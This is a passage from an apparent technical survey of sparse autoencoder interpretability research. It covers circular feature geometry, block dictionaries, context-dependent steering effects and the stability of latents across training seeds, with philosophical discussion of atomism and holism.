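Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) used SAEs to find the best-known example of a concept represented as a circle, in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. They sorted the latents of a GPT-2 dictionary into 1,000 clusters with similar decoder directions, then rebuilt activation vectors from one cluster's latents at a time. In one cluster, the rebuilt vectors for the seven days of the week formed a circle in calendar order. Two other clusters contained circles for the months and for the years of the twentieth century. Mistral 7B, a larger model, also had circles for days and months.

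Two unrelated features plotted together take up two dimensions, just as a circle does. To exclude such cases, Engels and colleagues call a multi-dimensional feature reducible if rotating and shifting its coordinates can split it into two parts that are either statistically independent or never active together. For example, latitude and longitude might be independent, and breeds of dog might never be active together, so each would be a separate feature. A circle is irreducible because knowing one coordinate narrows the other down to two values, and no rotation makes either coordinate zero for most of the points. Real data meet these conditions only to a degree. When the team ranked the clusters by how irreducible they were, the days came 9th, the years 15th and the months 28th.

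They then tested whether models use the circles to answer prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly. The researchers replaced the starting day's position on the circle with another day's and set the rest of the vector to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole vector. When they tried points inside and outside the circle, the answer depended mainly on the point's angle. GPT-2 has the circles too but got only 8 of the 49 weekday questions right, so finding a circle in a model doesn't show that the model can calculate with it.

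### What a latent for Tuesday leaves out

Suppose the days of the week lie on a circle of radius 1, with Monday at (1, 0) and each later day a seventh of a turn further around.

| Day | Position | Cosine similarity to Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | (1.00, 0.00) | 0.62 |
| Tuesday | (0.62, 0.78) | 1.00 |
| Wednesday | (−0.22, 0.97) | 0.62 |
| Thursday | (−0.90, 0.43) | −0.22 |
| Friday | (−0.90, −0.43) | −0.90 |
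| Saturday | (−0.22, −0.97) | −0.90 |
| Sunday | (0.62, −0.78) | −0.22 |

The circle is compatible with fixed directions, because two fixed axes are enough to describe each day of the week. But latents can't have negative activity, so an SAE needs four of them to cover both ends of both axes, and their total activity for Tuesday is about 1.4. With one latent per day, the total is 1. The sparsity penalty therefore favours seven latents, each of which can have an accurate label.

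In that dictionary, "Tuesday" means that one latent has an activity of 1 and the other six are at 0, so the activities for any two days differ in the same way. If a network had arranged the days alphabetically around the circle, the SAE could have the same seven labels and activities. Someone who reads the label "Tuesday" knows from English that Tuesday lies between Monday and Wednesday, but in the dictionary that information is only in the angles between decoder directions.

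Splitting the Tuesday direction into components doesn't help. The directions for Monday and Wednesday add up to (0.78, 0.97), which is 1.25 times the direction for Tuesday. We could therefore split Tuesday into equal parts of Monday and Wednesday, which describes its position correctly but is absurd as an analysis of its meaning.

### Seven spokes or a ring?

If the network uses the circle as a continuous scale, positions between the days should also have meaning. Engels and colleagues found some evidence of this in Mistral 7B, where putting "very early on" before a day moved the day's vector towards the previous day, and "very late on" moved it towards the next.

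Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found similar but small shifts in Llama 3.1 8B. Clock times moved a day by at most about 6 degrees around the circle, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases like "very rainy" had effects of similar size. The researchers also asked the model to complete sentences like "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the vector for Wednesday halfway to a neighbouring day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. Moving it equally far along a direction outside the circle, which separated early from late, changed the prediction by one to two hours.

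As a prompt became less clear about whether a flight left on Monday or Tuesday, the vectors moved towards the centre of the circle instead of around it, so uncertainty didn't fill the gaps between days either. When Gupta and colleagues moved the vector around the circle at an early layer, the output changed slowly near each day and quickly in between. They conclude that the model has seven separate states that happen to form a circle.

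This makes it less likely that the model calculates by moving around the circle. The swaps by Engels and colleagues would have changed the answers just as much if later layers only identified the nearest day. Gupta and colleagues also cite Sheridan Feucht and others, who argue that Llama reasons about such cycles with base-10 addition.

Gupta and colleagues took 16-token excerpts from web pages that ended in a weekday and made seven versions of each, one for every day. Changing the context moved the representations of all seven days by roughly the same vector and mostly kept their arrangement. Subtracting this shared shift reduced the scatter within each day from 0.65 to 0.23 of the circle's radius. So the difference between Monday and Tuesday stays much the same from one context to the next, as we would expect if features had fixed directions. Weekdays may be a special case, since there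 are only seven of them. Gupta and colleagues leave continuous concepts such as colour for later work.

### Capturing a shape or tiling it

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* distinguishes two ways a dictionary can represent a shape. It captures the shape if one small group of latents can rebuild every point on it, with their relative activities giving the position. It tiles the shape if each latent is active on only one region, as in the dictionary with seven weekday latents. In a messier form of tiling, which the paper calls dilution, many overlapping latents are active at each point and no small group can rebuild the shape.

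Five SAE designs trained on Llama 3.1 8B mostly produced dilution. The reconstruction of a shape kept improving as the researchers added latents, even after the latents far outnumbered the dimensions that the shape occupied. Among the latents for years, some responded to the last digit, and so were active for every tenth year, while others carried information about the decade. An atomist would accept these latents, because digits and decades are sensible parts that many years share. But 1999 and 2000 share neither a last digit nor a decade, so this description doesn't capture that they are consecutive.

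It is also hard to tell which latents belong to the same shape. Engels and colleagues grouped latents by the similarity of their decoder directions. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* tested this measure on latents for colours, days and temperatures, and found that it did not separate the three families. Measures based on which latents were active together worked better. The best of them also took into account that some latents exclude each other, as latents for Tuesday and Friday would. The test used only three latents per family, but it suggests a problem for Grindrod's version of holism, which relies on the closeness of directions, because latents can be closely related in meaning without having similar directions.

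### Larger units

Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, replace single latents with blocks of *b* directions. The reconstruction is

$$\hat{x} = \sum_{g \in S} z_g D_g$$

where $D_g$ contains the directions of block $g$, $z_g$ contains its *b* coordinates, and $S$ is the set of active blocks. In two of their three designs, these are the *k* blocks with the longest $z_g$. The length of $z_g$ shows how strongly the concept is present, and its direction shows where on the shape the input lies. A single block with two directions could represent all seven weekdays. Tuesday would be (0.62, 0.78) in that block, and using both coordinates would cost no more than using one.

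On artificial data made by adding up known shapes, the three designs recovered 93% to 97% of the variance of each shape, compared with about 53% for a TopK SAE. This test favoured them, because the data had exactly the structure the method assumes. The results on DINOv3, a vision model, are more informative. Fel and colleagues calculated how many bits were needed to describe its activations to a given accuracy, and blocks of two to four directions needed the fewest. Much of the saving comes from needing fewer bits to identify which units are active. Picking one block out of 100 takes about 7 bits, while picking three separate latents out of 300 takes about 22. Blocks that could use 16 dimensions used only about three on average.

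Fel and colleagues also re-examined the curve detectors in Inception v1, a group of neurons that each respond to curves at a narrow range of orientations. Earlier work with SAEs had found latents that divided up the orientations more finely. Fel and colleagues instead found a single block that was active at all of these orientations, with coordinates that gave the orientation. They conclude that the separate latents are an artefact of the SAE. The curve detectors are a stronger case for shapes than the weekdays are, because orientation is continuous. Any list of separate curve features has to divide it somewhere, and another dictionary could divide it at different points.

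Within a block, no single coordinate has its own meaning, because rotating the axes leaves the reconstruction exactly the same. The block as a whole can still have a fixed label, such as "orientation of a curve", because it always uses the same subspace and its contribution adds to those of the other blocks. The method therefore still has atoms, but they are larger and have internal structure.

### Shapes made of separate atoms

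Peng and colleagues reply that shapes like these are compatible with one-dimensional atoms. Correlations between the atoms' activities can produce a shape even if their directions are unrelated.

Suppose a network has four perpendicular features for winter, spring, summer and autumn, and each date activates the one or two nearest. Midwinter is represented as (1, 0, 0, 0) and a date halfway to spring as (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0). Over a year, the vectors form a closed loop. A plot along the two directions of greatest variance shows the seasons in order around a centre, even though each feature has a fixed direction and label. In support of this explanation, Peng and colleagues report that small sets of latents reproduce the shapes for dates and colours, and that their colour latents work for colour codes, ordinary text and images.

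Shapes can also arise because a network has too few dimensions for its features. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to compress records of which of 10,000 common words appeared in a passage. Each word was a separate feature by construction, but the directions for the months still formed a circle, with "Christmas" aligned with "December". Overlapping directions are useful here because the presence of "December" makes "Christmas" more likely. As the researchers gave the network more dimensions, the directions for the months became perpendicular and the circle disappeared.

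Even independent features can form a regular shape, such as the pentagon of five features in "Toy Models of Superposition". *Spectral Superposition* (2026) therefore distinguishes incidental interference from structural interference, in which features share dimensions because of real structure in the data. It argues that treating features as independent directions loses information when their geometry reflects how concepts are related.

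The atomist reply works better for some shapes than for others. Prieto and colleagues also trained a network to say where one American city lies relative to another. The network learned a map, which correlations in the data couldn't explain because no pair of cities occurred twice. Keeping only the two map coordinates reduced its accuracy from 98% to 93%, while removing them reduced it to 22%. An atomist can accept this map, because "how far north" is a good label for a single direction. The circles that networks learn for modular addition, which works like a clock, are harder to divide this way. Their coordinates are the sine and cosine of an angle, and neither identifies a number without the other.

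### How far the relations extend

Even if Tuesday gets its meaning from its place on the circle, that place is relative to the six other days, not the whole language. This is closer to molecularism than to holism. The definition of an irreducible feature also suggests the principled boundary that molecularists need, since a family would include whatever one can't separate into independent parts. But this boundary is only statistical, and two things can be statistically related without either being part of what the other means.

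The circle of months suggests that the boundary may not be sharp. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) traces this circle to how often words occur together. How often two months occur together depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. Karkada and colleagues prove that word vectors learned from such statistics follow sine and cosine waves, which gives a circle. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the argument to other symmetries and uses it to explain why language models represent objects in the night sky on a sphere.

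When Karkada and colleagues removed every sentence that mentioned two months, the circle of months survived in word vectors of moderate size. Many other words also vary in frequency with the season, and those words were enough to put the months in order. The model therefore learns June's position from many words besides the other eleven months, but, as with Davidson's holism, the position can still be stable once learned.

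There is less evidence of precise relations across the whole dictionary. Li and colleagues looked for parallelograms among the decoder directions of Gemma 2 2B dictionaries. Four directions form a parallelogram if, for example, the step from Austria to Vienna is the same as the step from Switzerland to Bern. Their first search found mostly noise. They then examined the model's activations and found that unrelated properties, such as word length, distorted the shapes. Removing these properties made the parallelograms much clearer. However, their method chooses directions that separate known groups of word pairs, so we would expect those groups to become tidier.

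The relations are easier to see on a larger scale, where latents that tend to be active together also tend to have similar directions. When Li and colleagues divided the latents into two groups on this basis, one was mostly for code and mathematics, and the other for English text. Adding a third group mainly separated short messages and dialogue from scientific papers. A latent's group indicates very little about what the latent means.

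## How context changes what a latent does to the output

Nonlinear steps in later layers can make a latent's effect on the output depend on the context, even though its decoder direction is fixed. Several studies have measured how much this happens in real language models.

### From a fixed direction to a varying effect

Let $h$ be an activation vector and $d$ a latent's decoder direction. Steering replaces $h$ with $h + \alpha d$. If $\alpha$ is small, the change in the model's logits, its raw scores for each possible next token, is approximately

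$$\Delta \approx \alpha\, J(h)\, d$$

where the matrix $J(h)$ gives the sensitivity of each logit to each entry of $h$. The direction $d$ is the same in every context, but $J(h)$ depends on the whole prompt. It varies little in the one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied.

In deeper models, attention in later layers is one reason a latent's effect on the output varies with context. Liu and Deng (2026) point out in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* that the vector a latent adds can change which earlier tokens a position attends to, or how strongly later positions attend to that position, without promoting any particular token. If a latent helps the model find and copy an earlier word, its effect on the output depends on which word the model copies.

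Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, measured how much a latent's effect on the output varies with context in four models. Duan added each latent's decoder direction to the vector for the last token of many Wikipedia passages and recorded how the logits changed. The score is the average cosine similarity, ignoring sign, between the individual changes and the latent's mean change. The ranges below cover the averages for groups of latents that Duan had predicted would steer cleanly or badly.

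| Model | Layers after the steered point | Similarity to the mean change |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 1 | 0.80–0.88 |
| GPT-2 Small | 4 | 0.54–0.61 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 13 | 0.17–0.21 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15 | 0.20–0.22 |

A score of 0.2 is very low. If all the changes are the same size, changes in two different contexts have an average similarity of at most about 0.04. Scores are much lower in the two models with many layers left before the output, which is expected if later layers cause the variation. But these models are also larger and use different types of SAE, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the remaining layers. Duan could partly predict how consistent a latent's effects would be from its geometry and activity, but in the two larger models, the latents predicted to steer cleanly were not significantly more consistent on new passages.

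Research on steering vectors had already found similar problems. Researchers usually make a steering vector without an SAE, by averaging the differences between activations for opposite answers to the same questions. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tested such vectors on 40 datasets about traits and behaviours. On several datasets, steering pushed the model the wrong way for almost half of the inputs. Some of the variation depended on whether the desired answer was option A or B, even though the researchers had balanced the options when making the vectors.

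In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2026) found that steering was more reliable when the individual activation differences used to compute a vector pointed in similar directions. Some of the unreliability may therefore come from summarising several features, or a curved representation, with one vector. A latent that merges several of the network's features could have inconsistent effects for the same reason, even if each feature had a consistent effect.

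### Removing one latent in many contexts

The most detailed study of latents is *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, by Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026). They used three SAEs trained on one layer of Gemma 2 2B, each with about 65,000 latents. For each context in which a latent was active, they ran the rest of the model twice, once on the SAE's full reconstruction and once on the reconstruction without that latent. The difference between the two sets of logits is the effect of removing the latent. Starting both runs from a reconstruction keeps the SAE's own error out of the comparison. They then studied the shape of the cloud formed by each latent's logit differences, with one difference per context and up to 64 per latent.

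The distinction between value-like and pointer-like latents comes from programming, where a value is a piece of data and a pointer gives the location of a piece of data. A value-like latent is tied to fixed information, such as a fact about Paris, while a pointer-like latent supports an operation, such as repeating an earlier word, that acts on whatever the prompt supplies.

The search for value-like latents used RAVEL, a test of whether an intervention can change one fact about something without changing others. The method searches for a small set of latents that can be transferred from a prompt about Tokyo to one about Paris to make the model place Paris in Japan without changing other facts, such as the city's language.

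The pointer-like latents came from four tasks:

- repeating the word that followed the same random sequence earlier in the prompt
- finding a pair of words among distractors and giving the label that the prompt had assigned to it
- applying rules about invented categories, such as "Every storpist is a stopin"
- translating single words, a mixed case because the answers depend on vocabulary the model already knows

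A latent qualified for a task if it was active on at least 90% of the examples, with a similar requirement within most groups of related prompts. These latents matter for the tasks. The labelling test included only examples that the model had answered correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. Removing nine qualifying latents of the TopK SAE together cut it to 18.4%, while removing nine other latents with similar activity left it at 93.6% on average.

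Hoang and colleagues counted a latent as having one consistent direction if its changes had an average pairwise cosine similarity of at least 0.8. They also looked for clouds of changes that lay along two opposite directions, formed several separate groups, or stayed within a few dimensions. They called a cloud diffuse if it spread over many dimensions without any of these patterns. Some clouds fit none of these categories. The table leaves out value-like latents with too little data to test.

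| Latents | Tested | One direction | Low-dimensional | Opposite or grouped | Diffuse | No label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value-like, ReLU | 7,715 | 5 | 1,078 | 12 | 1,860 | 4,760 |
| Value-like, TopK | 1,167 | 14 | 424 | 11 | 277 | 441 |
| Value-like, Matryoshka | 1,750 | 6 | 530 | 3 | 452 | 759 |
| Pointer-like, all three SAEs | 239 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 74 | 159 |

Only 80 of the 239 pointer-like latents received a label, and 74 of those were diffuse. The total combines separate lists for each task, so a latent on two lists counts twice. The translation task accounts for 57 of the entries. Value-like latents were low-dimensional far more often, but hardly any had a single direction. For example, removing a latent for France might favour rival countries in one sentence and affect words for languages in another.

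Many latents have no label, which makes it hard to estimate how common each pattern is. But not many of the unlabeled latents are consistent, because a latent without a label has also failed the test for a single direction.

That test is strict, however. Suppose half of each change (measured by squared length) is the same in every context and the other half is unrelated across contexts. Any two changes then have a similarity of 0.5, so the latent fails although it has a substantial constant effect. The measure also ignores the size of a change and weights very unlikely tokens as much as likely ones. The results therefore show that few of these latents do nearly the same thing everywhere, but their effects could still have a reliable part that is shared across contexts.

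The contrast between the two groups is also less clear than their names suggest. For the ReLU SAE, the search for latents about countries selected 12,900, about a fifth of the dictionary, and it is hard to believe that they all carry facts about countries. The pointer-like latents were selected for being active whatever the correct answer was, so they were unlikely to promote one word consistently. Hoang and colleagues studied only one layer of one fairly small model, and they don't know whether larger models would give the same result. They also note that the logits reflect everything that happens after the SAE's layer. A latent's effect might be quite uniform one layer later and spread out only after that.

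### What activates a latent and what the latent changes

A latent's label usually describes the passages that activate it, which may have little to do with its effect on the output. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of latent: input features, which mainly capture patterns in the text, and output features, which have an understandable effect on what the model writes.

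Two scores for each latent use a list of the 20 tokens that its decoder direction would promote most if it went straight to the output. The input score is the share of the latent's most activating tokens that are on this list. The output score measures how much a strong activation of the latent promotes the listed tokens when the model continues the phrase "In my experience,". In Gemma 2 2B and 9B, latents in early layers tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero, while latents in late layers tended to show the reverse. Few latents scored high on both.

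One latent in layer 8 activates on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82, but its output score is almost zero. Weak steering with it had no recognisable effect, while strong steering made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A latent in layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Moderate steering with it made the model produce a fluent sentence about a girl's messy hair.

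Choosing latents by output score improved steering on a public benchmark. When Arad and colleagues kept only latents with a score of at least 0.1, results rose from 0.293 to 0.546 in one layer of Gemma 2 9B and from 0.387 to 0.470 in another, gains of about 86% and 21%. They describe the improvement as two- to threefold, but that compares the filtered results with the benchmark's original SAE results, 0.191 and 0.140, rather than with their own unfiltered run. The output score also comes from a single neutral phrase, so it can identify latents that have an understandable effect but can't show that they have the same effect in other contexts.

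Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, studied methods that choose latents by how closely their activity tracks a behaviour. In their example, Gemma 2 9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the continuation of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the latent that one method ranked first for this kind of question barely changed that probability. Removing the latent ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, even though this altered the activations only a quarter as much. Guo and colleagues picked the example after seeing their overall results, so it does not show how common such mismatches between rank and effect are.

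If two latents are always equally active but the output depends only on the second, both track the output perfectly, yet removing the first does nothing. Guo and colleagues prove a more general result. Ordinary prompts vary the activations along only some directions, so two models could behave identically on all of those prompts and still respond in opposite ways to a push along a different direction. In their experiments, nearly all of a typical steering push lay outside the directions in which they had seen the activations vary. That isn't surprising, because they compared at most eleven prompts at a time, which can differ along at most ten directions.

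The model's sensitivities predicted the effect of removing a latent much better than the latent's activity did. For each prompt, Guo and colleagues calculated how the answer's probability would respond to a small change in the activations, and used this to predict what removing a latent would do. Across four models, these predictions got the direction of the effect right in 91–97% of the cases where there was one, compared with 17–35% for predictions from the latent's activity. The second range is below 50% partly because the activity method predicted no effect for any latent that was inactive at the final token, and such predictions counted as wrong. A latent's effect can thus be quite predictable in a given prompt, although the prediction comes from $J(h)$ for that prompt rather than from the latent's label.

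Labels predict effects better for latents that track a single word. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) removed such latents at every layer of several models. This lowered the logit for the latent's own word by a statistically significant amount in 178 of 208 combinations of model, SAE and layer. Removing latents in early layers lowered the logit by disrupting later layers, while removing them in late layers affected the output directly. These results are averages over many latents, so they don't show that any one latent behaves the same way in every context. The researchers also selected latents whose decoder directions resembled the word's own vector, which favours this result. Still, it is good evidence that for some simple latents, the label predicts at least the direction of the main effect.

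### Stronger steering and missing neighbours

A latent's effect can also depend on the steering strength and on which other latents are available. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) studied a latent from a small Qwen3 chat model. The latent's top passages suggested the label "AI self-disclaimer". Without steering, 87.5% of the model's answers to questions about itself contained a disclaimer. Strong steering with the latent reduced this to zero, the opposite of what the label suggests. At half that strength, the model replaced the disclaimer with the voice of a contemplative philosopher, although only a minority of these answers were fully coherent. In a Gemma 2 2B chat model, steering against a similar latent caused a clearer switch to a different voice, which spoke as "we".

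These interventions are very large. The one that produced the philosopher added a vector about a third as long as a typical activation vector in the prompt. The results are a good reason not to trust a label tested at only one strength, but they are weaker evidence about what the latent does in ordinary use.

In another experiment, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen suppressed three Qwen latents with labels about the philosophy of mind, AI disclaimers and wonder. Suppressing any one of them left the model's recipes and instructions for changing a tyre intact, but suppressing all three reduced these texts to sentence skeletons filled with placeholder words. The combined push was nearly twice as large as each single one, but its size alone is unlikely to explain the result, because random pushes that distorted the activations to a similar degree rarely had the same effect. A detector found placeholders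 in 7 of 72 texts after the joint suppression and in 6 of 2,400 after random pushes.

A latent's effect on the output can depend on the rest of the network's state. The latent could still have a meaning of its own, although a holist might take this dependence as evidence that it doesn't. Ordinary backup systems work in the same way. If a car has two brake circuits, each has the same function whether or not the other works, even though disconnecting one may make little difference while the other works and a great deal when it doesn't.

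### Does a varying effect imply a varying meaning?

Critics of context-free labels could argue that if a latent does different things in different contexts, it means different things in them. This argument assumes a link between meaning and effects. An atomist who thinks that a state's meaning depends on what causes it can reject this assumption. On that view, the latent for "primary" means that the current word is "primary", whether the model goes on to predict "school", "election" or "colour".

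The missing premise is that a state's meaning is its functional role, roughly what it does within the system it belongs to. Smith claims a version of this, that a feature's meaning is its use in the network. The premise is most plausible for latents that carry out steps of a computation.

Even then, varying effects aren't enough. The word "not" has a fixed meaning, at least in its simplest use, where it turns a true sentence into a false one and the reverse. If we write 1 for true and 0 for false, adding "not" to a sentence with value $p$ gives $1 - p$, a change of

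$$(1 - p) - p = 1 - 2p$$

If true counts as 1 and false as 0, adding "not" changes a sentence's truth value by −1 when the sentence is true and by +1 when it is false. These effects are opposite, even though "not" has the same meaning in both cases. Its effect on what a reader expects next varies even more. "The shop is not open" suggests a wasted journey, while "the wound is not infected" is good news. A test that looked for one consistent direction among the effects of "not" would not find one.

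This fits easily within a functional theory, because the role of "not" is the rule rather than any one of its results. The same may be true of pointer-like latents. Suppose that removing a copying latent lowers the logit for "apple" by 2 when the word to be copied is "apple", and the logit for "car" by 2 when it is "car". The two changes have a cosine similarity of zero, but "promotes the word to be copied" describes the latent's role in both prompts. Hoang and colleagues explain their diffuse clouds in much the same way, pointing out that a shared function need not produce a shared direction in the logits.

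Varying effects therefore count against a fixed meaning only if no single rule covers them. In a trivial sense, some rule always does, because the network's weights determine what a latent will do in any context. Guo and colleagues' predictions rely on this, and they require the whole model and the particular prompt. If no shorter rule could predict the effects, holists would have a strong case, because nobody could state the latent's role without describing the rest of the network. As with labels for when a latent is active, an atomist who accepts the functional premise needs a short rule that predicts the latent's effects on new prompts.

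We don't yet know whether pointer-like latents have such rules. Removing whole sets of them made the model miss correct answers that differed from prompt to prompt, which fits a rule like "promotes the word to be copied". But almost any serious damage to the model lowers accuracy, and Hoang and colleagues didn't measure accuracy after removing single latents. A more direct test would change only the word to be copied and check whether the effect of removing one latent moves to the new word. If it did so reliably, the latent would have one role despite its diffuse effects. If the effects changed in ways no short description could predict, the case for a context-free meaning would be much weaker.

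## Whether different dictionaries and models share features

If features are self-contained units of a network, separately trained dictionaries should find the same ones. Testing this requires a criterion for when two latents are the same feature. Latents can be compared by at least three criteria, namely their decoder directions, their patterns of activity and their effects on the output. Two latents can match on one of these but not the others.

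### Same direction, same activity or same effect

Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, define a similarity for each candidate. Decoder similarity is the cosine similarity between the two decoder directions. For activation similarity, let $f$ and $g$ be the activities of the two latents on the same input, and let a bar mark an average over many inputs. The similarity is

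$$\frac{\overline{f g}}{\sqrt{\overline{f^2}\cdot\overline{g^2}}}$$

which is 0 if the latents are never active together and 1 if their activities are always in the same proportion. Causal similarity compares how the output changes on each input when one removes either latent.

Suvorikova and colleagues prove that decoder similarity and activation similarity can disagree completely, even if the reconstruction is perfect. If all the activation vectors lie along one direction but vary in length, one latent could be active on vectors up to length 2 and another on longer ones. Their decoder similarity would be 1 and their activation similarity 0. Conversely, if blue and square always occurred together and equally strongly, their latents could have perpendicular directions but identical activity.

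Two latents with nearly identical decoder directions can have different effects on the model's output. Suppose their directions are $u + 0.1v$ and $u - 0.1v$, where $u$ and $v$ are perpendicular and of length 1. The cosine similarity is 0.98, but if later layers respond only to $v$, the two latents push the output in opposite directions.

Which criterion matters most depends on what gives a latent its meaning. If its meaning comes from what activates it, we should compare when latents are active, and if it comes from the latent's function, we should compare effects. Direction seems less important, since two networks could use different directions for the same purpose. Directions are also hard to compare between models, because the models' activation spaces have different dimensions, as Fodor and Lepore objected to Churchland. But directions are easy to compare within one model, so most studies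 of repeated training use them.

### Dividing a latent among several partners

Pairing latents one to one works badly if one dictionary has split or absorbed a latent from the other. Suvorikova and colleagues therefore use optimal transport, which moves one distribution onto another while minimising the total distance the mass travels. Each latent's mass is its share of the dictionary's total average squared activity, and the distance between two latents is greater the lower their activation similarity. The method matches the whole dictionary at once, with a small penalty that favours spreading the mass out.

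The earlier example of absorption, in which four of 100 female words are "Lily", shows how this works. Without absorption, the total squared activity is 100 for the female latent and 4 for the Lily latent. With absorption, it is 96 and 8. Ignoring the spreading penalty, the optimal plan moves 96 units from the first dictionary's female latent to the second's female latent, and the other 4 to the second's Lily latent. This 4% of the female latent's mass is the share that the second dictionary absorbed.

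Real latents can also correspond unequally. In two dictionaries for a tiny model trained on children's stories, one latent in each was most active on "mom", "dad" and "my". On stories about families, the plan moved 98.75% of the first latent's mass to the second, but this made up only 54.76% of the second latent's mass, so the second has several other counterparts and the first has almost none. On this approach, whether the two are the same feature has no yes-or-no answer. Fodor and Lepore would probably object that this measures similarity, not identity. Suvorikova and colleagues agree that these shares don't establish that two latents mean the same or have the same effects.

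In the tiny model, dictionaries disagreed about 2.6% more on stories about families than on stories about animals, and all 190 pairs of the 20 dictionaries differed in this direction. About two thirds of the difference came from changes in how active each latent was, and the rest from changes in which latents were active together. But three larger models, with ten dictionaries each, showed no clear difference between the topics. The average can also hide changes in particular latents. In the tiny model, the share of mass that went to particular partners differed between the topics in 91 of 120 tests. A match on one kind of text is therefore only weak evidence of a match on another.

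### One model, different starting points

Training an SAE starts from random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two TopK SAEs with different seeds on one layer of Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order. Each SAE had 32,768 latents. They matched each latent in one SAE to a different latent in the other so that the average cosine similarity was as high as possible, once using the encoder weights and once using the decoder directions. A latent counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7.

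Only 42% of the latents were shared. In dictionaries of about 131,000 latents for Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared. Across nine SAEs trained on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the latents in a typical dictionary had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Longer training increased the overlap, while wider dictionaries and more active latents reduced it. ReLU SAEs overlapped more than TopK SAEs, which may help explain why Leask and colleagues found counterparts for 94% of latents in their smaller GPT-2 dictionaries.

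Some of the unshared latents had very good labels. One label, for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, scored 0.87 out of 1. That latent's partner in the other dictionary was active on short strings inside longer words. So an accurate label doesn't show that another training run would find the same latent. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activation space, not a list of the features the model really uses. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, gives similar advice and recommends reporting how stable latents are across seeds.

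Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *Position*. They measure consistency as the average cosine similarity between latents after the best one-to-one pairing. TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents reached 0.80 on another part of Pythia-160M. Common latents were more consistent than rare ones, averaging 0.96 in the most frequently active group and 0.51 in the least frequently active. A language model also rated the similarity of paired latents' automatic labels from 1 to 10. Ratings averaged 8.3 for pairs with a cosine similarity above about 0.58, and 1.7 for the least similar pairs.

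An average of 0.80 doesn't mean that 80% of latents match, so it isn't directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's 42%. But the two studies disagree about which SAEs are most consistent. Song and colleagues ranked TopK above ReLU. They chose the settings that gave each type its highest consistency, and their ReLU dictionaries had many rarely active latents, which lowered the ReLU average.

The largest study supports Paulo and Belrose's conclusion. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and compared them with other types. They call a latent stable if at least 95% of the other runs contain a latent whose cosine similarity to it is at least 0.7, and unstable if at most 5% do.

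| SAE type | Average active latents | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| ReLU | 91 | 85.6% | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

ReLU SAEs were more stable than a TopK SAE even when they explained about as much variance, though they needed almost three times as many active latents to do so. Even with longer training, on ten billion tokens, about 8% of the latents in the main TopK setting were still unstable.

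Removing unstable latents did much less damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions than removing stable ones, even when four times as many were removed to allow for their lower activity. Labels for unstable latents often described fragments of words, while labels for stable latents more often described phrases or grammatical roles. Frequent patterns therefore account for most of the agreement between runs, and another run could easily miss a rare latent that interests a safety researcher.

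### What disagreement between seeds means

A network can have a correct list of features even if the dictionaries trained on it differ. Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 latents on artificial data with 80 known features. The latents that best matched the true features had an average similarity to them of 0.95, but the dictionaries' similarity to each other was only 0.77. When there are more latents than features, several latents can fit the same feature about equally well, and each run may learn a different selection.

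Gerasimov and colleagues suggest another explanation, in which the dictionaries find the same region of the activation space but divide it differently. For example, any two perpendicular axes in the plane of the weekday circle describe the circle equally well. To test this explanation, they generated data from 100 known directions in a 32-dimensional space, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Latents for the other 80 reappeared in nearly every run, while latents for those 20 reappeared about a quarter of the time, although the SAEs located the plane fairly well.

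In GPT-2, the unstable latents as a group also occupied similar subspaces in different runs. But these subspaces had an effective size of about 60% of the full space, and any two subspaces that large must overlap considerably. The toy experiment shows that this explanation is possible, but doesn't show that it accounts for most of the instability in real models. Where the explanation is right, the unit that reproduces across runs is larger than a single latent, like the blocks that Fel and colleagues used for curved shapes.

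### Latents in different language models

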